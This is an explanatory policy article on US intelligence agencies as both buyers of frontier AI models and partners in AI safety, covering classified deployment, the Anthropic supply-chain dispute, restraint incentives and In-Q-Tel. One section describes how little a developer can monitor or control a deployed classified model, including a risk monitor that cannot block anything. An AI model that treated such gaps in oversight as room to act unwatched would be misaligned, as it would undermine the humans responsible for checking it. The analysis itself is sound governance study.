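# Intelligence Agencies as Buyers of Frontier AI and as Partners in AI Safety

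## Intelligence agencies, frontier models and the two roles

An intelligence agency is a government body that collects and analyzes secret information. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since 2024, American intelligence agencies have used frontier models from private companies, some of them on networks that hold state secrets. Some of the same agencies also help the companies guard their models against thieves and foreign spies, and test the models for dangerous abilities. An agency in both roles wants to use what a model can do and is also supposed to help keep that ability from causing harm. Whether the first interest interferes with the second is an open question in AI policy. Most of the public evidence is American, and much of it comes from anonymous officials.

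### The agencies and who commands them

The US intelligence community has 18 members. Two of them, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, are independent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on national and defense intelligence. The other 16 belong to six government departments. Nine of the 16 are in the Defense Department, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.

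The CIA gathers foreign intelligence, much of it from human sources, and carries out covert action when the president orders it. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and signals, makes and breaks codes, and protects government systems that hold secrets. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) works with maps and imagery. Unlike the CIA, the NSA and the NGA are part of the Defense Department.

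The Director of National Intelligence nominally heads all of these agencies. Congress created the post in 2004, and Jay Clayton has held it since August 2026. The director reports to the president, advises him, and manages the National Intelligence Program, the budget that pays for much of what the NSA and the NGA do. But the Pentagon commands both agencies. Its intelligence chief, an under secretary, exercises "authority, direction, control, and oversight" over them on behalf of the Secretary of Defense, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on the position.

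Whether an intelligence agency belongs to the Defense Department usually doesn't matter to outsiders, but it did in 2026, when the Pentagon and the White House came to want different things from the same supplier. On February 27, after a contract dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that the statute behind that finding lets the secretary exclude a supplier from the Defense Department's own national security systems. The statute gives him no authority over what other agencies buy. The designation therefore applies to the NSA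 and the NGA, which are part of the Defense Department, but not to the CIA, which only the president's order could bind.

By April the two branches of the quarrel had come apart. Two courts had ruled in different directions, so that Anthropic could not take part in new Pentagon contracts but could go on working with other agencies, as Axios (2026), in *Anthropic*, reported. Meanwhile the administration was moving to put Mythos, a new Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, to work across the government. One of the few agencies that already had it was the NSA, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook*. That is, an agency under the Pentagon's command was using a model from a company the Pentagon was calling a danger in court. (The California court ruled the designation unlawful in August.)

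### What the agencies want models for

The oldest problem is the volume of data. The NSA takes in far more intercepted foreign communications and electronic signals from radars and weapons systems than its analysts can read. David Imbordino, who heads the agency's cybersecurity directorate, told a conference in September 2026 that the agency was looking at how AI could let it "triage so much more". Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* reports that he expected analysts to soon use AI to compare scattered pieces of information, which now takes days or weeks. Translation is part of the same job, since most analysts cannot use a foreign-language intercept until a person or a machine has translated it into English.

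The CIA's emphasis is on analysis and writing. Deputy Director Michael Ellis said in April 2026 that the agency would put AI "coworkers" into its analysts' software to draft key judgments, edit for clarity and check drafts against the agency's tradecraft standards. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Ellis said the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts", but he expected officers to be managing teams of AI agents within a decade.

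A model that finds weaknesses in code is useful for repairing one's own systems and for breaking into other people's, and the NSA has both jobs. On defense, Defense One (2026) reported in June that civilian and defense officials had been testing whether advanced models could find weaknesses in government systems. Officials say less about offense. The frankest remarks come from Brig. Gen. Reid Novotny, chief AI officer of U.S. Cyber Command, the military's command for computer warfare. He talked to Axios about what would happen "if we train a model to go hack an entire country", and argued that existing military rules on sparing hospitals and schools would cover it. Cyber Command also wants to be able to swap models at will, including Chinese ones.

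Agency officials have said openly that they want broad access to frontier AI. NSA Deputy Director Tim Kosiba said in August, "We want access to all the models" (Defense One, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026). In the April speech that Defense One covered, Ellis warned, without naming Anthropic, that "the whims of a single company" must not limit what the CIA can do with AI. In June, CIA Director John Ratcliffe told an industry audience that it would not be misplaced to call the abilities of frontier models "akin to digital nuclear weapons" (*Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, 2026). In the same speech, he promised to do everything possible to get top tools to CIA officers and said the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach.

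These are speeches and panel remarks, some given to the companies that sell the tools. They are good evidence of what the agencies want but don't reliably show how well the models do the work.

### How a commercial model reaches a classified network

A classified network is a government computer network that is cleared to hold secret information and cut off from the public internet. An analyst on such a network cannot use an ordinary account with an AI company, because the analyst's questions may themselves be secret, so the model has to be brought onto the network. Claude is the best-documented case because of the litigation, and it shows each stage of that process.

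Deployment starts with the developer, which trains the model and may prepare a special version for government. The Defense Department has used one such version, Anthropic's Claude Gov, since March 2025. It has fewer restrictions than the commercial product. By January 2026 its usage policy, the developer's rules on what customers may do, allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The developer also needs clearance as a company. Anthropic got its Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The developer's part in the deployment largely ends once it hands the model to the department or to a main contractor.

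Next comes a company that already does classified work, usually a cloud host, which owns the data centers, or a software contractor, which builds the programs analysts use. According to Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* (2026), Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, won a $600 million contract in 2013 to supply cloud computing to the intelligence agencies through the CIA, and opened its first region for Secret data in 2017. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) reports that Claude reached classified defense networks through a 2024 deal with AWS and Palantir, a data-analysis contractor. Such middlemen also affect how a developer's rules reach users. The Defense Department's platform partners were the ones who agreed to Anthropic's usage policy, so its rules reached soldiers and analysts indirectly.

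The system then needs accreditation, the government's formal permission to hold information of a given sensitivity. The Defense Department grades cloud systems by Impact Level. Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive unclassified information, and Level 6 (IL6) covers information classified up to Secret. The Defense Information Systems Agency, the Pentagon's IT support organization, gave the AWS Secret region its provisional IL6 authorization. The intelligence agencies follow their own directive, Intelligence Community Directive 503, which the AWS Top Secret cloud must satisfy. Services inside an approved data center may need separate approval. Amazon's Bedrock, through which customers use Claude and other models, needed its own authority to operate in the Top Secret cloud before agencies could use it there, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock launches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet*.

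All this is slow. AWS puts the usual delay at 18 to 24 months, though it says so while advertising a program to shorten it. Ratcliffe said that a few years ago the CIA took up to 24 months to buy new technology for the whole agency, then at least nine more for the security assessment, by which time the technology was out of date. The CIA now aims to finish most purchases within six months.

Accreditation covers the computer system, and the cloud provider and the Defense Department separately test each new Claude model before operational use. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. The approved copy then sits in a data center with no physical or network connection to the outside, where US citizens with security clearances provide support around the clock. The copy does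 not change there, and Anthropic cannot patch it the way a software firm patches a program. A better Claude is a whole new model, which has to go through the testing again.

Intelligence agencies give each officer only the secrets that the officer needs to know, but a model trained on all of an agency's files might reveal any of them to anyone who asked in the right way. The common solution is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up relevant documents in a separate library and passes them to the model along with the question. German gives the example of an analyst covering Iraq who asks how many warships are in the Persian Gulf. The system searches a library holding only the documents that this analyst may see, and the model writes an answer from them. If the analyst asked about Chinese weapons, the search would turn up nothing. Many such systems erase the exchange when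 the session ends, so the model retains none of the secrets it has handled.

### What the developer can no longer see

Anthropic's safeguards on the commercial version of Claude watch for harmful use as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Very little of this protection is available on classified networks. Claude Gov has a limited monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the monitor cannot block anything. Anthropic also cannot see the prompts, alter the deployed model or shut it down. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated these facts as undisputed and described the usage policy as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic would probably learn of an agency's violation only if someone reported it.

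The Pentagon had assumed nearly the opposite. Its memorandum justifying the supply-chain designation warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. The court found nothing in the government's record to explain how the company could do that, and the government backed away from the claim. The evidence against the claim came from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the matter, but the government had good reason to rebut that evidence and did not. The evidence covers only Anthropic's models on Defense Department systems, and other suppliers may have negotiated more or less access.

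A developer in this position has to set any limits it cares about before the handover, by training them into the model or writing them into the contract. Afterwards, what it knows about misuse or mistakes depends on what the customer chooses to report.

### Security and restraint

People who call an intelligence agency a partner in AI safety can mean two quite different things.

One is security, which means protecting models, their weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) and their developers from theft, sabotage and espionage. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the civilian cyber defense agency CISA published a warning that Chinese companies were distilling American frontier models on an industrial scale. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, which can copy much of the other model's ability without stealing its weights. A spy agency can contribute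 knowledge of what the foreign side is doing, which a company mostly lacks.

The other is restraint, which means delaying, limiting or withholding the development, release or use of a model because of its dangers. An executive order of June 2, 2026 provides a mild example. As Defense One describes it, the order's voluntary arrangement lets developers give the government access to models with advanced hacking ability for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The delay applies to those partners and not to the government, which may also be a customer.

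An agency can do a lot for security without doing anything for restraint, so we can infer little about one from a good record on the other.

The NSA set up its AI Security Center in September 2023, after an agency study identified the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security challenge, according to Schneier's *NSA AI Security Center*. The center is part of the NSA's cybersecurity mission and works with companies, universities and other agencies to defend American AI systems, using what the NSA learns from foreign intelligence.

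The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the Commerce Department, leads unclassified tests of commercial models for dangers such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons. Developers take part under voluntary agreements and often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements that NIST (2026) announced in May also allow testing in classified settings.

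CAISI has since changed its name, and its website now calls it NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) reported at the end of September that a presidential order had replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage. Some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate, according to *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026). Nearly everything written about the center before the change uses the older name.

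## The argument that a buyer makes a poor safety partner

The case against intelligence agencies as safety partners starts from what they buy. An agency that relies on frontier models, the argument goes, will be of little help when somebody has to hold one of those models back. The argument has four premises:

1. A buyer wants the newest capability early and with few refusals.
2. A safety partner must sometimes ask for delay, for limits, or for the publication of bad results.
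3. These wants collide in the cases that matter most.
4. An agency that holds both roles will usually put its mission first.

Different writers defend different parts of this, and each part faces a serious objection.

### Speed and refusals

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a June directive on AI in national security, President Trump told agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". He gave them 120 days to change their buying procedures so that officials would no longer work with weaker models than the public has.

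The Pentagon has been the clearest about wanting models that refuse few requests. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) quotes a January memo in which Defense Secretary Hegseth told his department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman, a procurement lawyer at George Washington University, thinks this wording covers refusals built into a model as well as limits in a contract. Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo binds the NSA and the NGA but not the CIA.

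But governments are also cautious customers. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, expects government and corporate buyers to be more averse to risk than consumers. That fits the slow accreditation of classified systems and the new round of tests for each Claude model. Agencies also have selfish reasons to be careful. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes how a model with a hidden loyalty could go "blind" when analyzing intelligence that would incriminate whomever it favored. Anyone who relies on a model for intelligence work needs to rule that out, and Trump's memorandum requires systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

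This objection is right about models that fail their users. But a model that writes working code for breaking into computers every time is reliable to the NSA. The danger is that somebody else will use it or that the agency will use it badly, and neither is a fault in the product.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) of the AI Now Institute doubt that even the ordinary caution will last. They compare AI with nuclear power. The engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear risk of about 100 deaths a year per million people, and legislators and regulators had a large part in deciding what the public would accept. AI has no agreed threshold of this kind. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and safety organizations have instead set looser standards, which they justify by a supposed arms race with China, and that military adoption then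 speeds up, compromising both safety and security. Their case rests mostly on history and on the changing use of terms such as "red-teaming", and they blame the technologists more than the agencies.

### What a safety partner has to ask for

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes fairly concretely what restraint would require. She imagines a US government project to build AI that matches people at every mental task. The project would set risk thresholds beyond which development had to stop, and both technical staff and leaders could call an emergency pause. Separate teams would measure and manage the risks. A board of technical experts would have legal authority to block the training of a new model. An agency working with a private company has none of these powers, but it would have to be willing to ask for something similar.

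One reply is that a partner can be very useful without asking a company to delay or hold anything back, for example by helping it protect its models. Hastings-Woodhouse herself cites a RAND report which found that companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing model weights without government help. In his memorandum, Trump told the Defense and Energy Departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to offer willing companies such help, including threat intelligence, joint attack exercises, staff vetting and better protection for data centers.

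The premise therefore holds only when the partnership is about restraint. Publication is a harder case, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into a bank would help the next attacker, and an agency can have good reason to keep it secret. But the agency still has to tell someone who can act on the result, even if only the developer or a committee of Congress.

### Whom the restraint binds

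The roles of buyer and safety partner conflict most over hacking, because the NSA wants the same ability that makes a model dangerous. They conflict less over biological weapons, because a spy agency loses almost nothing when a safeguard stops a model from helping with pathogens. A hold on the whole model, however, would still deprive the agency of everything else the model does.

Even with hacking, a lot depends on whom the restraint binds. Delaying public release keeps a model from ordinary customers but takes nothing from an agency that already has it. The White House's June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, for example, gives the government a head start of up to 30 days.

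The one large American attempt to restrict foreign access went badly for the buyers, although such limits ought to suit a spy agency too, since its targets and rivals are abroad. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts that in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get licenses before supplying its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. Defense One reported that parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 until the administration lifted the restrictions.

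Agencies accept limits on their own use of AI that come from the law and from their own rules. NSA Deputy Director Tim Kosiba said that a human would always have to "double-, triple-check" that the agency's use of AI was legal. But agencies object to limits that somebody else sets and interprets, such as a supplier's ban on domestic surveillance or a rule that an outside body must approve certain operations.

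Restraint on development means dropping a line of research or not training a more capable model. A buyer would normally oppose this, because the agency would give up tools it might have had next year, and rivals may carry on. An apparent exception is the request to pause research on breaking encryption, which VandeHei (2026) reported in December in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. The NSA has pushed back on that report, according to Barrett (2026) in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

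A buyer may therefore favor limits on public release and foreign access while opposing limits on development and its own use. Anyone who looked only at the limits it favored would think the agency was cautious.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a new model is very good at breaking into computers, and holding it back for 60 days would give software companies time to fix the weaknesses it can find. The numbers below are invented and the units are arbitrary. The hold prevents 30 units of harm, but the agency counts only 10 of them, the harm to government systems and its own operations. Using the model is worth 10 units a month to the agency, so it would lose 20 by going without it for 60 days.

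The agency gains 10 from either version of the hold. It opposes a hold that binds everyone, because it would also lose 20, but supports one that spares its own access, because it would lose nothing. A body that counts all of the harm supports both holds.

| | Agency's reckoning | Reckoning with all the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hold binds everyone | 10 − 20 = −10 | 30 − 20 = +10 |
| Hold spares the agency | 10 − 0 = +10 | 30 − 0 = +30 |

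This can happen even if the agency cares about the harm. It opposes the hold on everyone whenever it counts less than 20 of the 30 in harm, so an agency that counted more than half of the harm could still oppose it.

The example assumes that the agency's own use does no harm, which is why the hold that exempts the agency comes out best in both columns. If that use caused more than 20 of the 30, perhaps because a break-in tool leaked, a hold that exempted the agency would avoid less than 10, and the body that counts everything would prefer a hold that binds everyone. The example also leaves out the hospitals and companies that could have used the model to find their own weaknesses, and the rival developer who might release something similar on day 20.

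It also treats exclusive access as worth no more to the agency than shared access. A weakness that nobody else can find stays open for longer, so an agency that breaks into foreign networks may benefit from the hold and ask for a longer one than the public needs. A buyer can be biased toward too much restraint on others as well as too little on itself. In practice, someone also has to estimate the numbers, and the people best placed to do that may work for the agency.

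### Why the mission might win

*Too Many Things to Do* (Biber 2009) offers a theory of why an agency would count only part of the harm. Biber treats Congress as a principal, which delegates work, and a federal agency as its agent, which does the work and knows more about it. He relies mainly on two results from the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. The first is that an agent that has to show results on several tasks will neglect one that is a substitute for the rest, meaning that effort on it makes the others harder. The second is that the agent will favor tasks whose results the principal can measure accurately. Biber concludes that agencies will do too little about hard-to-measure goals that conflict with easy-to-measure ones.

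Restraint fits that description. An agency can count the reports it wrote and the networks it got into, but nobody can count the attacks that didn't happen because a company held back a model for two months. The distortion Biber predicts appears even in an agency that wants exactly what Congress wants, as long as Congress can't be sure of that and has to reward what it can see. His examples are civilian, such as the Forest Service's preference for timber over conservation, though the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, is a closer parallel.

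Biber's theory, however, gives no reason to expect the NSA to neglect security. A model is worth less to the agency once it has been stolen, because a rival can use it or study it to prepare defenses. Guarding the weights therefore makes the agency's main job easier, so the two tasks are complements.

Some evidence comes from other fields. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) compares a broad set of US federal agencies and finds that those with more programs perform worse. This seems to be largely due to programs that require an agency to both support and restrain the same target, which leaves its staff unsure which to put first. An agency that buys from an AI company, protects it and tests its models is in much the same position.

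But splitting the jobs also has drawbacks. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) confirms with a formal model that unclear priorities do damage, and shows that one agency with competing missions can still do better than two separate ones when the underlying tasks need coordination. An agency that attends only to its core mission has its own weakness, which Lee (2019) calls selective attention.

The NSA has dealt with this problem for decades. Malcomson's *Which Cyber Side Are You On?* (2016) explains that the agency kept its code-protecting and spying divisions separate from its founding in 1952 until it announced a merger in 2016. The separation was always delicate because the spies could exploit any flaw that the protectors found and kept secret. According to FCW's *Official* (2016), Curtis Dukes, who had run the protecting side, defended the merger by saying that the two divisions had found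 it difficult to share. The NSA maintains that the two missions complement each other and help it detect threats. This is the agency's judgment of itself, but it reasonably explains why defenders would want to work near spies.

The claim that the mission wins is best read as describing a tendency. The tendency should be strong where restraint requires the agency to give up something it can measure, weak where restraint applies to others, and absent from most security work.

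Regulatory capture is a separate worry. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó defines it as the process by which special interests affect state intervention of any kind. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), which quotes him, considers AI especially prone to capture because the technology changes fast, a few firms hold most of the resources, and officials depend on those firms for expertise. The process "need not be a corrupt one", according to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

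Under capture, an official comes to see things as the supplier does. A buyer's conflict of interest would exist even if the supplier never lobbied anyone, and the two can favor opposite policies. A draft of the June order gave the government up to 90 days of early access, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that a few last-minute calls derailed the signing planned for May. The agencies had an obvious use for the longer access period, so if anyone's interest shortened it, it was the sellers'.

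### How buying could do harm

The simplest way a buyer can weaken safety is by pressing for speed. A customer in a hurry may accept thinner tests, and finding a serious flaw in a model is awkward once thousands of officials use it. Guariglia (2026), in *Statement of Matthew Guariglia*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, charges that the Pentagon is already deploying models without the rigorous testing and trial periods of earlier administrations. Gledhill, in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*, warned that Congress was about to weaken the requirements for tests that check contractors' promises. *Governance as a “Blocker”* argues that the Pentagon's new AI strategy gives procurement staff wide power to waive rules just as retirements and layoffs thin their ranks, so fewer people may be left to object. These sources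 all discuss the Defense Department as a whole, and how far the NSA has cut its own testing is not public.

The government can use its contracts to put pressure on suppliers' terms. Hegseth's memo gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. This language lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, whatever the supplier would prefer. The effect may spread well beyond the military. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) pointed out that the Defense Department is the government's largest buyer of technology and that its conditions can become de facto rules elsewhere. Tillipman notes that the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has already proposed a similar clause. Competition makes it hard for any one company to resist. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that at least one rival,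 presumably xAI, would in effect offer to do whatever the government wanted.

Secrecy about test results could hide a danger from everyone except the customer. Under the June 2 order, the government uses a classified benchmark to judge models' hacking ability and shares the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, and that the standard has no public definition. *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (Whitford, 2026) reported that by July, technology companies and policy groups were both worried about the lack of transparency. Guariglia also complains that secrecy keeps lawmakers from learning when models make mistakes.

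Secrecy can also hide restraint. VandeHei reports, without naming his sources, that the NSA occasionally slows unreleased models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If that is true, the public record makes the agency look less restrained than it is. But outsiders cannot distinguish a restrained agency from one that finds a danger and keeps quiet because the danger is useful. In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) predicts a permanent split between commercial AI and a classified branch whose abilities the public cannot measure or govern. So far, though, the best-documented classified models are versions of commercial ones.

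The buyer and its suppliers also depend on each other. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders relied on Claude so heavily that, if Anthropic told the military to stop using it, the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready. A customer that dependent can hardly recommend withdrawing the model. It also has to keep its suppliers happy. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms and concluded that the Pentagon should offer the firms quick, flexible, negotiated deals. This is sensible advice for a buyer, but an official trying to attract a firm is badly placed to bring it unwelcome test results.

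Trump's memorandum tells agencies to buy from several suppliers so that they don't depend on one. This makes it easier to drop a dangerous model, but also to drop a supplier that insists on limits. The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

### How buying could help

By using a model, an agency learns things that a test may miss. An analyst who works with it every day learns where it makes things up, and an operator who uses it against a well-defended network learns whether its hacking ability works against real defenders. A body that only tests models has to guess at much of this. But the knowledge is useful to developers only if the agency shares it, and the agency probably won't share what it learned from a successful attack on a foreign network.

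A buyer also has a stake in keeping model weights from rivals. VandeHei describes a fear among intelligence officials that China could steal American companies' work on code-breaking. Such a theft would harm an agency that plans its operations around frontier models, whereas an agency with no use for them might regard it as the company's problem.

A large customer can demand security that a developer would otherwise put off. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026) argues that governments should write legal and policy aims into technical requirements, so that they influence a system's design before anyone deploys it. A buyer making such demands uses the same power that lets it remove a supplier's limits. If the contract protects only the copy in a classified data center, a thief could still steal the weights from the developer's own servers.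 Useful terms would therefore cover the company's whole operation, including staff with access to the weights.

The NSA's technical staff may be its most valuable contribution. VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the top models by attacking them. That understates the experience of CAISI, which has tested commercial models since 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute. Uren, a former analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, credits CAISI with that head start in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (2026). He would draw on the intelligence agencies where they have expertise, as they do in hacking, but would not put them in charge of assessing models, because the NSA does not know chemical and biological weapons well.

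## In-Q-Tel, Palantir and the first classified use of Claude

American spy agencies were getting technology from Silicon Valley long before they bought language models. In 1999 the CIA founded In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in young companies whose products the agency might want. One of those companies was Palantir, which brought Claude onto classified networks in 2024. In-Q-Tel's investments give the agencies some influence over the firms that make their tools. That influence barely extends to the companies that train frontier models, but In-Q-Tel perhaps has a good deal of influence over the smaller companies around them.

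### How In-Q-Tel works

By the late 1990s, start-ups were making software that the CIA wanted, but the smaller ones had no interest in government contracts. Smith (2014), a partner at the law firm Arnold & Porter, told a National Academies meeting that In-Q-Tel followed the pattern of the strategic investment groups at Intel, Motorola and Disney. Such groups invest in start-ups mainly to gain access to useful technology.

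In-Q-Tel maintains that it is neither a government entity nor part of the CIA, but the government funds it. *Meet the CIA-backed venture fund behind Palantir, Anduril* (German, 2025) puts the taxpayers' contribution at around $100 million a year. The CIA can also steer the fund's priorities through the five-year charter and annual contract, with its work program, that Smith describes. Other agencies have joined over the years, including the NSA, the NGA, the FBI and Cyber Command, and the fund now also works with British and Australian intelligence.

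In-Q-Tel mainly uses technology development agreements, in which it typically invests between $500,000 and $3 million and the company adapts its product to the agencies' needs. For example, a start-up that transcribes customer-service calls might get money to make its software work offline and handle languages that its commercial customers don't need. In-Q-Tel also makes equity-only investments, usually of $250,000 to $500,000, mainly to get an early look at the technology. Either way, it receives a small stake and becomes a board observer, which normally lets it attend meetings but not vote. In-Q-Tel (2024) described itself to an investor panel as a non-controlling investor that invests alongside venture capital firms.

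The method can work quickly. In-Q-Tel invested in a mapping company called Keyhole in 2003, and says the government's mapping agency was using the software to support troops in Iraq within weeks. Google later bought Keyhole and turned the product into Google Earth. Palantir has become a far bigger business, worth $250 billion in mid-2025 according to German, more than Lockheed Martin.

Critics in the press have pointed out that In-Q-Tel doesn't follow the usual procurement rules, that a few of its board members had ties to companies it backed, and that its chief executive earns $2 million. It keeps some of its investments and its total spending secret. German's estimate of that total, based on 25 years of tax filings, is $1.8 billion or more. In-Q-Tel's net assets rose from about $100 million in 2011 to $930 million at the end of 2023, according to Sherwood News.

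### Which AI companies it has backed

In-Q-Tel does not appear to own part of any company that trains frontier models. In its newsletters for the three quarters from fall 2025 to spring 2026, it announced investments in 31 companies, none of them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or xAI. The closest are two smaller laboratories, Sakana AI and Odyssey. Sakana AI, listed in the fall 2025 *IQT Quarterly Recap*, is a Japanese developer that experiments with designs inspired by evolution and collective behavior. Odyssey, listed in the spring 2026 edition, builds "world models", which simulate how physical surroundings behave.

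In-Q-Tel is a minor investor even in Sakana AI, which named 20 investors in a $200 million funding round and listed In-Q-Tel last. If In-Q-Tel invested $3 million, the top of its usual range, it supplied 1.5 percent of the money.

Some of In-Q-Tel's holdings are secret, so public lists can't rule out a stake in a frontier developer. But it's hard to see what such a small stake would achieve. By November 2024 Anthropic had raised about $7.6 billion. An investment of $3 million would have been 0.04 percent of that, and In-Q-Tel's entire yearly budget would have been 1.3 percent.

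The fund matters more among companies that supply, test or build on models. The AI chip makers Groq and Cerebras were in its portfolio by 2024, according to its summer 2024 newsletter. More recent additions include Bifrost AI, which generates artificial training data, and Armadin, whose AI agents attack a customer's network to find weaknesses. In-Q-Tel's *Quarterly Recap Blog* describes Armadin and Cylake, which sells security software to organizations that avoid the public cloud, as cybersecurity companies.

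They are the only two among the 31, and neither specializes in protecting AI models from theft. The deal database Pipeseed lists two earlier investments that come closer: Dreadnode, which makes tools for attacking AI systems to expose their flaws, and Edera, which isolates AI programs from one another on shared computers. So security is a small part of In-Q-Tel's investments.

### What a small investor can change

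In-Q-Tel can't block a decision as an observer with a tiny stake, so its leverage has to come from what else it offers. It pays for development work and introduces companies to customers they could not reach alone. O'Donnell and Rugamer (2026), in *Exclusive-CIA-backed investor helped top German drones firm break into US*, report that the fund helped the drone maker Quantum Systems get an early foothold in the United States. In-Q-Tel's approval also attracts other investors. It has claimed that each dollar it invests usually draws about $40 from commercial funds. At that rate, $3 million would come with $120 million, though some of those investors would surely have invested anyway.

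This is a lot of influence over a company of ten people, and some of it makes products sturdier. In-Q-Tel's specialists examine a company closely before investing. One chief executive recalled "a bunch of PhDs sitting in my office for two or three months". German also describes a start-up called Altaeros, whose unmanned communications blimp tore apart during a demonstration for an agency he doesn't name. The agency suggested a stronger fabric from one of the military's suppliers, and the next version worked. An agency that planned to run an AI agent on its own network could similarly push for better defenses against tampering.

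But In-Q-Tel's chief executive, Steve Bowsher, says its goal is "pilots and adoptions", meaning that officials try a product and then keep using it. This goal rewards reliability, and also security when an agency refuses to use insecure products. It doesn't reward restraint, because if a start-up held back a hacking tool for six months to keep criminals from copying it, In-Q-Tel would have a pilot that hadn't yet become an adoption. The CIA could change this by writing other goals into the annual work program. It may already have done so for some companies, but outsiders don't know.

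The latest expansion came in October 2026, when the Pentagon's Critical Technologies Office agreed with the CIA and In-Q-Tel that the fund would scout companies for the office in six fields, including applied AI. The aim is to get prototypes into battlefield evaluations within 12 months, according to *Pentagon's Critical Technologies Office Partners With In-Q-Tel to Speed Tech to Warfighters* (2026). Michael Dodd, the assistant secretary in charge, wants his department to become an "agile, credible, and rapid customer".

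### The agreement of November 2024

In 2024, Anthropic needed an accredited system that could run Claude on secret data and a partner that knew how the government buys, rather than In-Q-Tel's money. Meta was in the same position with its Llama models. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* explains that both developers relied on established contractors to meet the security and procurement requirements.

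In June 2024, Amazon began offering two of the smaller Claude 3 models in its marketplace for the intelligence community. On November 7, Anthropic and Palantir announced a partnership with AWS to give intelligence and defense agencies access to the Claude 3 and 3.5 models. Earlier that month, Palantir had added Claude to its AI Platform, which connects language models to a customer's own data. The platform ran in Palantir's IL6 environment on AWS's cloud. IL6 covers data only up to the Secret level, so this agreement did not by itself give Claude access to Top Secret material.

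Agencies would therefore use Claude as a component of Palantir's product. Anthropic got its first direct agreement with the Pentagon's AI office only in 2025, according to its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit against the government. Amazon hosted the system and was also a key investor in Anthropic, as Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* noted. The companies did not name any agency or give a price.

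The tasks the companies listed were mostly office work on a very large scale: processing complex data quickly, spotting patterns and trends, and reviewing and preparing documents. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, cited as the model an American insurer that had used 78 AI agents to cut an underwriting process from two weeks to three hours. The last task was vaguer. Claude would help officials make better decisions in "time-sensitive situations while preserving their decision-making authorities". The companies did not specify which decisions they meant, which on a defense network could range from rerouting a supply convoy to choosing a target.

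Sankar called Palantir the first industry partner to bring Claude into classified environments. Scientific American reports that Claude was, by public accounts, the first large language model to operate inside classified systems. Public accounts would not include any model that an agency had kept secret.

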